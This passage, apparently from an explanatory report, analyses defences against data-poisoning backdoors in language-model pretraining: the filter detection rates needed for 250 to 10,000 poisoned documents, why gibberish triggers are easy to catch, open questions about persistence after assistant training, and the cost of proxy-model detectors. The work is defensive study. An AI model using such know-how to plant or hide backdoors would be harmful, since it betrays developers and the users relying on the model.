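The required TPR is 60% for 250 poisoned documents, 90% for 1,000 and 99% for 10,000. The formula does not include the size of the dataset, so a larger dataset does not require a higher TPR. At the same FPR, however, filtering a larger dataset removes more clean documents for each poisoned one.

These numbers apply to a simple backdoor. Gibberish is also unusually easy to filter, because any language model assigns it low probability, so filtering it successfully would be weak evidence that a defence can catch fluent poison. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex behaviour such as stealing data. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. Further training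 on clean text slowly weakened a related backdoor that switched the model's language.

Detectors that need a throwaway model are also expensive to use here, since training a second large language model only to inspect the data would double the largest expense. Training cost grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so training a 600-million-parameter model on the same 260 billion tokens would cost about 5% as much as training the 13-billion-parameter one. The smaller model would be useful only if it also learned the backdoor, which remains untested because Souly and colleagues trained their smallest models on at most about 24 billion tokens.
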